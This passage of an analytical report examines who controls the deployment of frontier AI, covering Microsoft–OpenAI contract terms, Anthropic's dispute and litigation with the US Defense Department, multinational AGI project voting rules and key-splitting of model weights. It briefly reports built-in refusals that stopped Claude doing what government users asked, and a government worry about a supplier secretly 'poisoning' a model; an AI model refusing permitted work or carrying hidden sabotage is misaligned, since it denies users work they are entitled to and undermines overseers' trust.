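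A week after the October agreement, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The investment was hard to reconcile with a term that still made Azure the exclusive host of OpenAI's programming interface, through which other companies build on its models. On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the contract again. OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft's licence still ran until 2032 but was no longer exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, regardless of its technological progress.

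| | Supply of compute | Microsoft's licence | Effect of declaring AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | Microsoft only | Exclusive, for technology short of AGI | Microsoft gets no rights to the AGI system |
| January 2025 | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity | As before | As before |
| October 2025 | OpenAI may buy from anyone | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Once a panel verifies it, revenue payments and access to research end |
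| April 2026 | As before, and OpenAI may sell through any cloud | Until 2032, no longer exclusive | Revenue payments no longer depend on it |

### What exclusive supply was worth

As OpenAI's only supplier of data centres, Microsoft had strong leverage over it. This could not last, because OpenAI's success attracted other suppliers, and each new contract made Microsoft easier to replace.

Microsoft used its temporary advantage better than Britain had used its uranium. It obtained shares in OpenAI and a licence with a fixed end date, both of which would outlast the advantage. By 2026 OpenAI could leave Azure for most purposes, but it could not take back the shares or the licence. A government that expects to supply most of a joint project's chips for only a few years should probably settle its permanent rights early too.

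OpenAI's growing independence won it the freedom to sell through Microsoft's rivals, but the AGI clause disappeared while OpenAI's bargaining position was improving. OpenAI apparently wanted its restructuring and its new customers more than the right to cut Microsoft off. Britain made much the same choice when it bargained with its uranium in January 1948.

At the trial, a lawyer suggested to Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, that developing AI took massive amounts of computing power. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". That position would be hard to maintain in a race with other developers, but OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft did follow from a decision to build the largest models it could. A partner with smaller ambitions would have had less reason to tolerate a breach.

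More suppliers also make a joint veto harder to enforce. When every OpenAI model ran on Azure, Microsoft could have stopped one by switching off the machines. Now OpenAI can run a model on Oracle's or Amazon's machines if Microsoft objects. For OpenAI, having more companies hold working copies of a model increases the risk that one will test it on people without asking.

### Does the joint board still exist?

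It is unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still meets. In its October 2023 paper, written when the partnership was at its closest, Microsoft described the board as active and expected its process "to evolve over time". The employee who explained the model's withdrawal in April 2024 referred to the company's board, which may have been the joint one or a separate Microsoft body with the same name. The trial testimony concerned events in 2022 and 2023.

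Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company decides whether to release AI systems and models, and OpenAI formed a safety and security committee in 2024. Each company could therefore review its releases without the other. The contract terms they announced in October 2025 and April 2026 dealt with licences, payments and cloud services, and did not mention a joint board.

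The board may have continued without publicity, but the companies have less and less reason to keep it. In 2021 they were releasing the same models through one cloud. Microsoft now develops its own models and may pursue AGI without OpenAI. OpenAI now sells through Microsoft's competitors and is unlikely to want to give Microsoft advance notice of every release, let alone a veto.

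## Anthropic and the US Defense Department: a supplier's limits on use

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This was a supply contract, not a joint project, and neither side had promised to share authority over the product. But Anthropic's terms barred the Department from using its Claude models for two purposes, and in early 2026 the Department demanded that the company drop both limits. The dispute tested whether a private company can keep limits on the use of its product when a state objects.

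### What the terms allowed

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

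Anthropic's terms for the Department were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed the Department to use the system for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting the system select and kill targets without human control.

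Anthropic had no right to approve each military use, so these fixed limits were not a consent clause, but they might have become more like one. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, said that Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions at a meeting on 4 December 2025, but that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get one. He described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". In 1950, an American official had worried about waiting for the British Cabinet to debate an atomic counterattack, and waiting for a company to grant an exception would have been even harder to defend.

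### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense), ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

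The Department argued that elected leaders and the law, "not unelected tech executives" in Hegseth's words, should decide what the military does. On this view, a supplier has no mandate to forbid a use that Congress has left legal. Another worry was that somebody has to interpret a limit while an operation is under way. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeal judges noted a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. The dispute probably concerned an episode in which an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about such a use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Department that the company had no objection, and Lin found no evidence that it had tried to stop anything.

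Amodei accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued against autonomous killing mainly because Anthropic, which had trained and tested Claude, did not think the model was reliable enough for a task where a mistake might be so grave. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

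A supplier's stronger argument is the one about reliability, because it rests on knowledge that the customer may lack. Filling gaps in surveillance law is Congress's job, but a company doesn't need a mandate from voters to decline to sell something. The Department's complaint about a "veto" was overstated as long as it could buy another model. The complaint would be stronger if only one company made a model good enough for the work.

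Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Department had no interest in either use, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two sides were arguing over a principle, and either could have given way with little immediate harm to its operations or its safety.

### Ultimatum and punishment

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

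Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department and others. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. Hegseth then banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

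The formal designations came in early March. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth used two statutes, which is why two courts have ruled on the dispute.

| Measure | What it did or would have done | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions | Threatened on 24 February, not used |
| President's order of 27 February | Stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
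| Hegseth's ban on contractors, 27 February | Stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even unrelated to defence | The government conceded that no statute allowed it, and Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under a procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Exclude Anthropic from purchases for national security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful in August |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) | Keep Claude out of the Department's supply chain | An appeals court upheld it in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

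Several agencies acted within hours. State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. Anthropic made that estimate for a lawsuit, and an early court order blocked much of the damage. Still, the estimate suggests that a government can threaten a supplier with much larger losses than the end of its own contracts.

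The government did not always act as if it feared Anthropic. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

### Who could switch Claude off?

Michael justified the designation in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the Department had crossed one of its limits.

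Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it had no part in running a model after supplying it to the Department or a main contractor. It could not see the Department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded a score for how risky each prompt seemed, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software could not block anything. It also could not send out a small update, as the maker of an ordinary program might. Anthropic would have to train a replacement, the Department and its cloud providers would test it, and the Department would decide when to install it.

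The Department and its contractors were in effect the host partner. The two limits existed only in writing, and Anthropic would probably not have known if somebody had ignored them. Lin's order mentions no breach, which is weak evidence that none took place.

By the summer the government had stopped relying on the risk of a remote shutdown. It told the court that its real concern was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of its model. Lin was not persuaded, because the Department tests each model on the kinds of tasks planned for it, and because any software supplier could in theory poison its product.

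Anthropic had one form of control that did not depend on the contract. It could train a model to refuse certain requests, and the refusals would remain wherever the weights were deployed. The appeal judges gave this some importance. According to Stanciuc, they noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. At least one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Department could easily find open refusals in testing, so their main effect would be to make it choose another model.

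### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. In California, Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no chance to respond first, and had misapplied a law aimed at sabotage by an "adversary" to a supplier that openly insisted on its terms. She rejected one claim, ruling that Anthropic had not shown that the President lacked the power to tell agencies to stop using its products.

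The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered only the designation under the 2018 law. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during the war with Iran, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

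Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges suggested at the hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the supply-risk label. The same two ruled for the Department on 25 September. They found "ample support" for its view that Claude was a security risk, and held that it was for the President and the Secretary "to determine how best to balance the competing risks". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented.

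Both rulings can stand for now because the courts were applying different statutes, but they are much harder to reconcile on free speech. The appeal judges thought the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department considered essential, not because of the company's views. Hegseth's ultimatum supports their reading, since he demanded that Anthropic accept the term and did not ask it to stop talking. Lin's reading better explains the breadth of the punishment. A dispute over a military contract gave the government no obvious reason to stop the Treasury from using Claude, and Hegseth in his post and Michael in his memorandum both complained about the company's public statements.

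Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. Three rulings are a small sample. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November.

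At the start of December, the designation under the 2018 law therefore barred Anthropic from military work. Lin's ruling still protected its business with other agencies and its private dealings with defence contractors. What happened to its existing contracts is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic in March, but government lawyers argued to Lin that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

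### The other suppliers

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many other vendors and that none had raised such concerns. His January memorandum applied to all of them, so any developer signing a new contract was supposed to accept "any lawful use".

OpenAI announced a deal with the Defense Department within hours of the Department's break with Anthropic. The deal apparently included a "safety layer", which suggests that OpenAI sought protection in how the system worked rather than in a ban on particular uses. In a staff memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater". His verdict needs some discounting, because OpenAI was a rival that had just replaced his company. Still, a safety layer would restrain the Department only if someone outside the Department could keep it switched on.

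Employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). But they did so in a personal capacity, and the Department needed only their employers' products.

### A contract against a sovereign

Even a complete victory in court would not put Anthropic's two limits back into the Department's contracts. The law may protect a company from punishment for insisting on a limit, but Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, accepted that the Department was free to choose another supplier. The Department would have found the limits much harder to avoid if every leading developer had insisted on them.

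A government customer can also do more than stop buying. Microsoft could press OpenAI only through money, computing resources and their contract, but the American government could threaten to compel Anthropic to provide its services, could bar it from federal work, and could frighten its other customers. Some of these measures were unlawful, but they took effect before any judge had reviewed them. The trade association CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling left contractors less certain about what might count as a supply chain risk.

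Anthropic nevertheless refused and kept refusing. It could do so partly because most of its customers were elsewhere, whereas OpenAI in 2023 had depended on Microsoft for all its data centres. Another reason was that the government still wanted Mythos, which only Anthropic could supply, although the copies of Claude on military systems would keep working without Anthropic's help.

In a joint project, Arden's government could not designate Brill, a foreign state, as a supply chain risk under a procurement law. But it could use such powers against a jointly owned company in Arden or the firm that runs the data centre. It could also pass a law that overrides the partnership, as the US did with the McMahon Act in 1946. Brill might then go to Arden's courts, but Anthropic still had no final ruling more than nine months after Hegseth's deadline. In that time, Arden could deploy the disputed model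 and train its successor.

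## Proposals for a multinational frontier AI project

No group of governments appears to have signed an agreement to build a frontier AI system together by early December 2026, so there is no actual release clause to examine. There are written plans, and the most detailed one borrows its voting rules from Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their shares, so a reader can work out from the treaty which members could have blocked others.

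### What governments have agreed so far

In 2026 governments mostly agreed to discuss, test and oversee AI. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Cuba, signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China describes as a body for international cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) referred to a "common responsibility in building advanced artificial intelligence" that is safe and widely available, which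 is a shared aim rather than a plan for a shared system.

Europe has probably come closest to a joint project. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, has called for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together. The Commission has also announced a scheme called the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued that this could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designed it properly. CERN announced a partnership with the French company Mistral in October to use AI in science, but that is a deal between a laboratory and a company.

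### Why the United States shared its satellites

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a global satellite system alone. Congress created a company for the purpose, COMSAT, which raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other country had joined. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, finds that the United States committed to a multinational system without consulting its partners and under little pressure from them.

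The United States had its own reasons. President Kennedy wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in space, and a satellite system that reached poor countries would win friends among them. The likely alternative was a network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would mainly have served rich countries. The United States also needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and it needed votes for radio frequencies in an international body where each country had one vote. European governments considered threatening to set up a rival system but realised they didn't have the technology.

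The members of Intelsat shared authority over satellites that carried telephone calls and television pictures. This did little harm to US security, because armed forces set up their own satellite systems. A frontier AI system is harder to share, since the same model might both draft advertisements and plan a cyberattack.

### One vote under the 1964 rules

Each member's votes matched its share of the costs. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) initially gave the United States 61.0 of 100 votes, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. Twelve smaller European members held the other 9.9. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's figures add up to 100 only with 61.0.

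The governing committee was supposed to aim for unanimity. If it failed, a simple majority settled ordinary matters. The United States held 61 votes, so it could decide these alone as long as members with at least 8.5 other votes attended the meeting. Fourteen listed matters, including the type of satellite, the main budgets, large contracts and launches, needed more support. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5, which meant a total of at least 73.5.

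Suppose the United States wanted a type of satellite that all the Europeans opposed, and Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the Americans. The votes in favour would total 61 + 3.75 + 2.75 + 2.0 = 69.5, four short of the number needed. The Europeans could therefore block the choice, but only for 60 days. After that, the margin for choosing the first global system fell from 12.5 to 8.5. This lowered the total needed to exactly 69.5, as the negotiators had presumably calculated, so the United States would win.

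If all 18 partners wanted a satellite that the United States opposed, their combined 39 votes would not be enough, however long they waited. The United States could therefore block anything, but it needed some allied support to act on the fourteen listed matters. No single partner had a veto. If Britain refused, the United States could seek the 12.5 votes it needed from the other partners, who held 30.6.

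A member that strongly opposed the result could leave at three months' notice after paying what it owed. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The distribution of votes is therefore a better guide to who had more bargaining power than to how members behaved.

### How the American share shrank

In the interim Intelsat agreement of 1964, the United States got good terms quickly and in return promised to renegotiate later. New members could dilute the US share of the votes, but only to just over half. The renegotiation began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973. According to a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the Americans wanted Intelsat to have a world monopoly, while most European countries and Japan wanted to keep the option of regional systems so that their electronics firms would get some of the work. The new agreement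 included a procedure for setting up separate systems. COMSAT also lost its job as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

JAXA, the Japanese space agency, reproduces the voting rules of 1971. No governor could cast more than 40% of the total vote, whatever their country's share. A substantive decision could pass with the support of either four or more governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, however few votes those supporters held.

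If the same dispute were over a satellite, with 20 governors and the United States at its 40% limit, the United States would need the support of at least three other governors with 26.7% of the votes between them to get its way. If it were the only country opposed, the other 19 governors would win with 60% of the votes, because 17 governors were enough to pass a decision whatever their share of the votes. The United States would need three allies to block a decision.

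The Americans had expected something like this. They thought their technical lead would shrink, so they wanted the most control in the early years, when the committee would choose the type of satellite, and gave up later influence that they expected to lose anyway. A company or country that leads in AI might instead expect its lead to grow, because it can use its models to build better ones. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance is growing.

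### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts these rules to a project that would build artificial general intelligence and eventually more capable systems. Its nine founding members would be five countries that already share intelligence with one another (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are important to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea). Taiwan could join later but would not be a founder, because its founding membership might keep China out. Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to build its systems.

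The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The project would set aside 10% for all countries that kept to its rules and sell the remaining 23% to later members. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes.

Voting power is based on equity, and most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Deploying a model and releasing its weights are "major decisions", which need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine). The United States could therefore block any deployment by itself. Any four founders could stop the United States from deploying a model, but Britain could not do so alone.

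The main text includes the six-founder test, but the draft treaty at the end of the same paper omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This omission could remove the partners' veto completely.

At first, only the founders would own voting shares. If only those shares count, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78%, and could deploy whatever it likes. It would keep that power until non-founding countries held voting shares worth more than 11% of the equity, which might never happen if companies bought most of the shares on sale. Amending the treaty also takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could abolish the deployment rule.

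The result is very different if the two-thirds means two-thirds of all equity, including shares that nobody has bought yet. The nine founders together would hold 67% against a requirement of 66.7%, so any founder with more than a third of a percentage point, including New Zealand, could block a deployment. Forethought warns that many details of its proposal must be wrong and offers them for criticism. This one is easy to fix, because the test of six founders gives the same answer however the shares are counted, but a real treaty would have to include the fix.

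| Rules | Share of the largest member | Can it act alone? | Can it block alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat 1964, ordinary matters | 61% | Yes | Yes |
| Intelsat 1964, fourteen listed matters | 61% | No | Yes |
| Intelsat 1971, substantive matters | 40% at most | No | No |
| Intelsat for AGI, ordinary matters | 52% | Yes | Yes |
| Intelsat for AGI, deployment (main text) | 52% | No, it needs five other founders | Yes |
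| Intelsat for AGI, deployment (draft treaty) | 52% | Perhaps, depending on which shares count | Yes |

When a project has only two partners, weighted voting either gives both a veto or lets one decide alone. If Arden has 52% of the votes and Brill 48%, a two-thirds rule gives each a veto, while a simple majority lets Arden decide alone. If seven more partners join, Arden could reach two-thirds with their votes instead of Brill's. Brill should consider this before it agrees to enlarge the project.

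The draft also lists "when to deploy a model" but does not specify whether that includes use inside the project. If it covers only release, the American majority could treat running the strongest models for research, and training their successors, as ordinary matters.

### If the United States ignored the vote

A founder that lost a vote fairly would have to accept the result, but it would be worse off if the United States ignored its vote. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, and the United States would always have more than a third of the votes, so it could block any penalty against itself.

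Forethought therefore relies on physical safeguards. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If it is technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require at least six of the nine. If any one government could use the kill switches alone, New Zealand would have much more power over the machines than it has in the vote.

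Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version, acknowledges in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". It suggests a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. An ignored partner could then shrink the project but not stop it, since an American government with the complete weights and half the chips would still have a very large AI system.

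### One laboratory on neutral ground

An older plan tried to avoid having a dominant host. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to train advanced AI. Its members would ban all other training runs above a limit, which the paper suggested setting at 10^24 arithmetic operations and lowering as methods improved. The United States and China might lead the founding group, and every other country could join. The laboratory would be cut off from the internet and be located somewhere neutral and secure, such as Singapore.

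The plan is much less detailed on deployment. The laboratory would have to verify that its results were safe before releasing them. It would first share scientific discoveries, such as new medical treatments, among the members. Later, if its general-purpose systems were safe enough, member states might deploy them and divide the profits. The plan specifies no vote shares, required majority or veto, and it gives an outvoted member no remedy. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), would let innovation go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts have determined" that it was safe and beneficial. It is unclear which leaders these would be, or what would happen if the leaders and the experts disagreed.

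Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside political feasibility, so it would be unfair to expect a complete set of governing rules. But they seem to have treated release mainly as a question of safety testing, and governments that accept the same test results can still disagree about a deployment. One government might want to sell a model to an ally that another is quarrelling with, as Germany and Britain disagreed over Eurofighter sales.

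Hosting the project on neutral ground in Singapore would at least keep the United States and China from controlling the machines, but it would make Singapore the host partner. A small country might be less tempted than a large one to seize the laboratory, though it would find it much harder to resist a large country that wanted a copy of the weights.

### A project without the United States

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its first members would be EU and European Economic Area countries, with trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would need €30–35 billion over its first three years. The aim is for it to be able to work on the world's most advanced systems, though not necessarily from the start.

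A Member Representative Board would guard the institution's mission. Two boards of independent experts, one of them called Scaling & Deployment, would provide guidance and public feedback, but the member countries would keep ultimate control. The experts' role therefore seems closer to consultation than to consent, although member countries would find it more embarrassing to ignore public advice than private advice.

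The institution would probably be a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that EU law provides for shared research programmes. A member that thought the others had broken the rules could presumably go to the EU's courts. That might be slow, but Britain had no court to go to under the Quebec Agreement.

None of these countries leads the others in AI the way the United States does, so none has an obvious claim to half the votes, which makes a balanced rule on deployment easier to negotiate. But the rule would cover a weaker system, at least at first, and would not restrain American or Chinese developers. The project would also still depend on the United States for chips, since the blueprint measures Europe's computing plans in Nvidia processors. Washington could attach conditions to those chips, much as it did to the American components in Storm Shadow.

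Interest in this kind of cooperation grew during 2026 among middle powers, the countries with some weight in AI but much less than the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match the two leaders alone but that together they can preserve some technological independence. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise them. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million for research and other projects on the subject, and mentioned roles in the chip supply chain, in building data centres, in independent testing and in verifying agreements. A country could fill all of these roles without owning a share in a frontier model, and some of them might give it more influence than a small share would.

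### Why would the leader accept a veto?

The most obvious objection to Intelsat for AGI is that the United States doesn't need it. American companies already build the leading models, and a president would probably struggle to justify to Congress giving the Netherlands a say over when they may be used. Roosevelt accepted a British veto in 1943 partly because Congress did not know about it, but a treaty for an AI project would almost certainly be public.

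Forethought replies that the United States would gain a good deal by joining:

- Its partners would share the cost. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and the eight smaller founders would pay for their 15%, or $150 billion.
- Researchers from other countries, and Americans reluctant to work on a purely national project, might be more willing to join.
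- The project would be first in line for advanced chips, and its members could agree not to supply its rivals.
- Outside checks would make it harder for anyone to abuse the technology.

This last benefit is a strong argument to American citizens but a weaker one to an American president, whom the checks would restrain.

The partners could also make threats. They could withhold chips or the machines that make them, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. They could build a competitor together, as European countries did with Airbus. Forethought also mentions cyberattacks and strikes on data centres.

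Most of these threats are hard to believe between allies. The threat about chips is much more serious, because the United States cannot currently replace ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips. This gives the partners a stronger position than Intelsat's European members had. But Forethought noted in 2025 that this leverage could weaken if the United States developed a domestic industry, or once it owned enough chips to build AGI. Britain's leverage from uranium had the same weakness. TSMC, the company that makes the chips, is in Taiwan, which the plan leaves out of the founding group.

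Forethought grants that many of the demands seem unlikely at present, but thinks governments would behave very differently if they believed AGI was close and feared total disempowerment. It also argues that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up little and still control the vast majority of what happens.

I doubt that this last argument carries much weight. If the United States gives up little, its partners also gain little. The main thing they gain is a say over deployment, the training rules and the release of weights, which are the decisions an American government would care about most. Giving partners a veto over these decisions is a small concession only if the United States expects that they will never use it.

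American leaders' beliefs about AI could make an international project more or less likely. Leaders who thought AI was about as important as electricity would care more about sharing the cost and have less to fear from a veto. Leaders who expected AI systems to improve each other extremely quickly would value a secure supply of chips more, but would also have more reason to want sole control. Forethought thinks an international project is more likely if leaders hold the second view, but that they are more likely to hold the first.

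### Delay

A project with many governments could be slow, and a competitor might overtake it while its members argued. Forethought lists this among the main drawbacks compared with a purely American project.

The proposal gives the partners influence over only a few decisions and lets the United States "call the shots day to day", as Forethought's introduction to the series puts it. This should work well for hiring, building and most research, but it helps less with deployment, which is one of the few decisions that need the partners' agreement. If every significant update counts as a new deployment, the founders might have to vote every few weeks.

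Forethought also wants the project to train models on three or ten times as much computing power as anyone would otherwise use. A large lead would let the project pause without falling behind. For people worried about safety, being able to pause for a few months at the right moment is one of the main reasons to have the project. A partner that delayed a release to finish testing would serve that purpose, but the voting rules would give the same power to a partner that was delaying to get a trade concession.

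Intelsat's 60-day limit gave objectors time to argue but made it harder for them to block a decision for long. A model may be out of date by the time its use is approved, so an AI project could copy this rule by requiring consent from six founders for the first two months and perhaps five after that. The project should also decide in advance whether a government that doesn't answer has refused.

Setting up the project could take longer than any vote. Intelsat's founders took two years to get from the American law of August 1962 to the agreement of August 1964, which was quick for a treaty. They managed it by starting with a small group and leaving the hardest questions for later. Forethought proposes the same approach, with an interim treaty that members would replace within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The partners would then renegotiate after the most important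 deployment decisions, when they might have little left to bargain with.

### Putting everything in one place

A joint project might also be dangerous if it succeeded. If its members banned all other frontier training, a few officials would control the most powerful technology in the world, with no competitor to turn to if they abused it. Forethought accepts that centralisation could concentrate power and reduce innovation compared with regulated private companies. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a single laboratory might make slower progress on safety than several groups trying different ideas, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative.

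Forethought replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than one country, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. The founders would also have to approve limits on how the developers train the AI, which should prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. This is a good argument against a purely American government project, but a weaker one against the present arrangement, in which several companies compete and no single government or company controls all the frontier models.

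Shared authority over deployment also depends on how much of the system each partner can inspect. Hausenloy and colleagues would limit access to the most advanced research for security reasons, and most countries would only join the ban on other projects and share in the benefits. Those countries would be voting on models they could not inspect. Giving every member access would make the votes better informed, but it would also make the model weights easier to steal.

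Most countries would have no vote on deployment. Forethought calls the founding group it proposes unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and says it isn't happy about this, but defends the arrangement as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making every decision. Countries outside the project could receive a share of the profits and limited access to its models if they stopped training their own.

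In a footnote to the newsletter version of Forethought's plan, the author says he has grown more hesitant about whether anyone should build such a project. He now thinks AI may improve itself less explosively than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives may do more to make it safe. If he is right, there is less need for a monopoly, and governments could share authority over one project while others competed with it, though their veto would then cover only their own model.

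## Technical locks on model weights and chips

The host partner can ignore the voting rules in the plans for a multinational project. Thor's two-key system gave Britain firmer control, since nobody could launch the missile without a British officer. Engineers have proposed three ways to give a partner in an AI project similar control. The partners could encrypt the weights and split the key between them, use chips that stop working without a licence from both partners, or divide the data centres between territories and monitor what runs in them. Parts of all three exist, but nobody appears to have built a working veto from them.

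### A key in five shares

Encryption scrambles the file of weights so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and the partners can split it so that none of them holds the whole. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key in 1979.

Suppose three more countries, Calder, Doone and Elster, join Arden and Brill, and the five want any three of them to be able to unlock the weights. Let the key be 42. A computer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and uses them to define the curve y = 42 + 3x + 2x². The height of the curve at x = 0 is the key. Each country gets a different point elsewhere on the curve.

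| Country | x | Share (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 1 | 47 |
| Brill | 2 | 56 |
| Calder | 3 | 69 |
| Doone | 4 | 86 |
| Elster | 5 | 107 |

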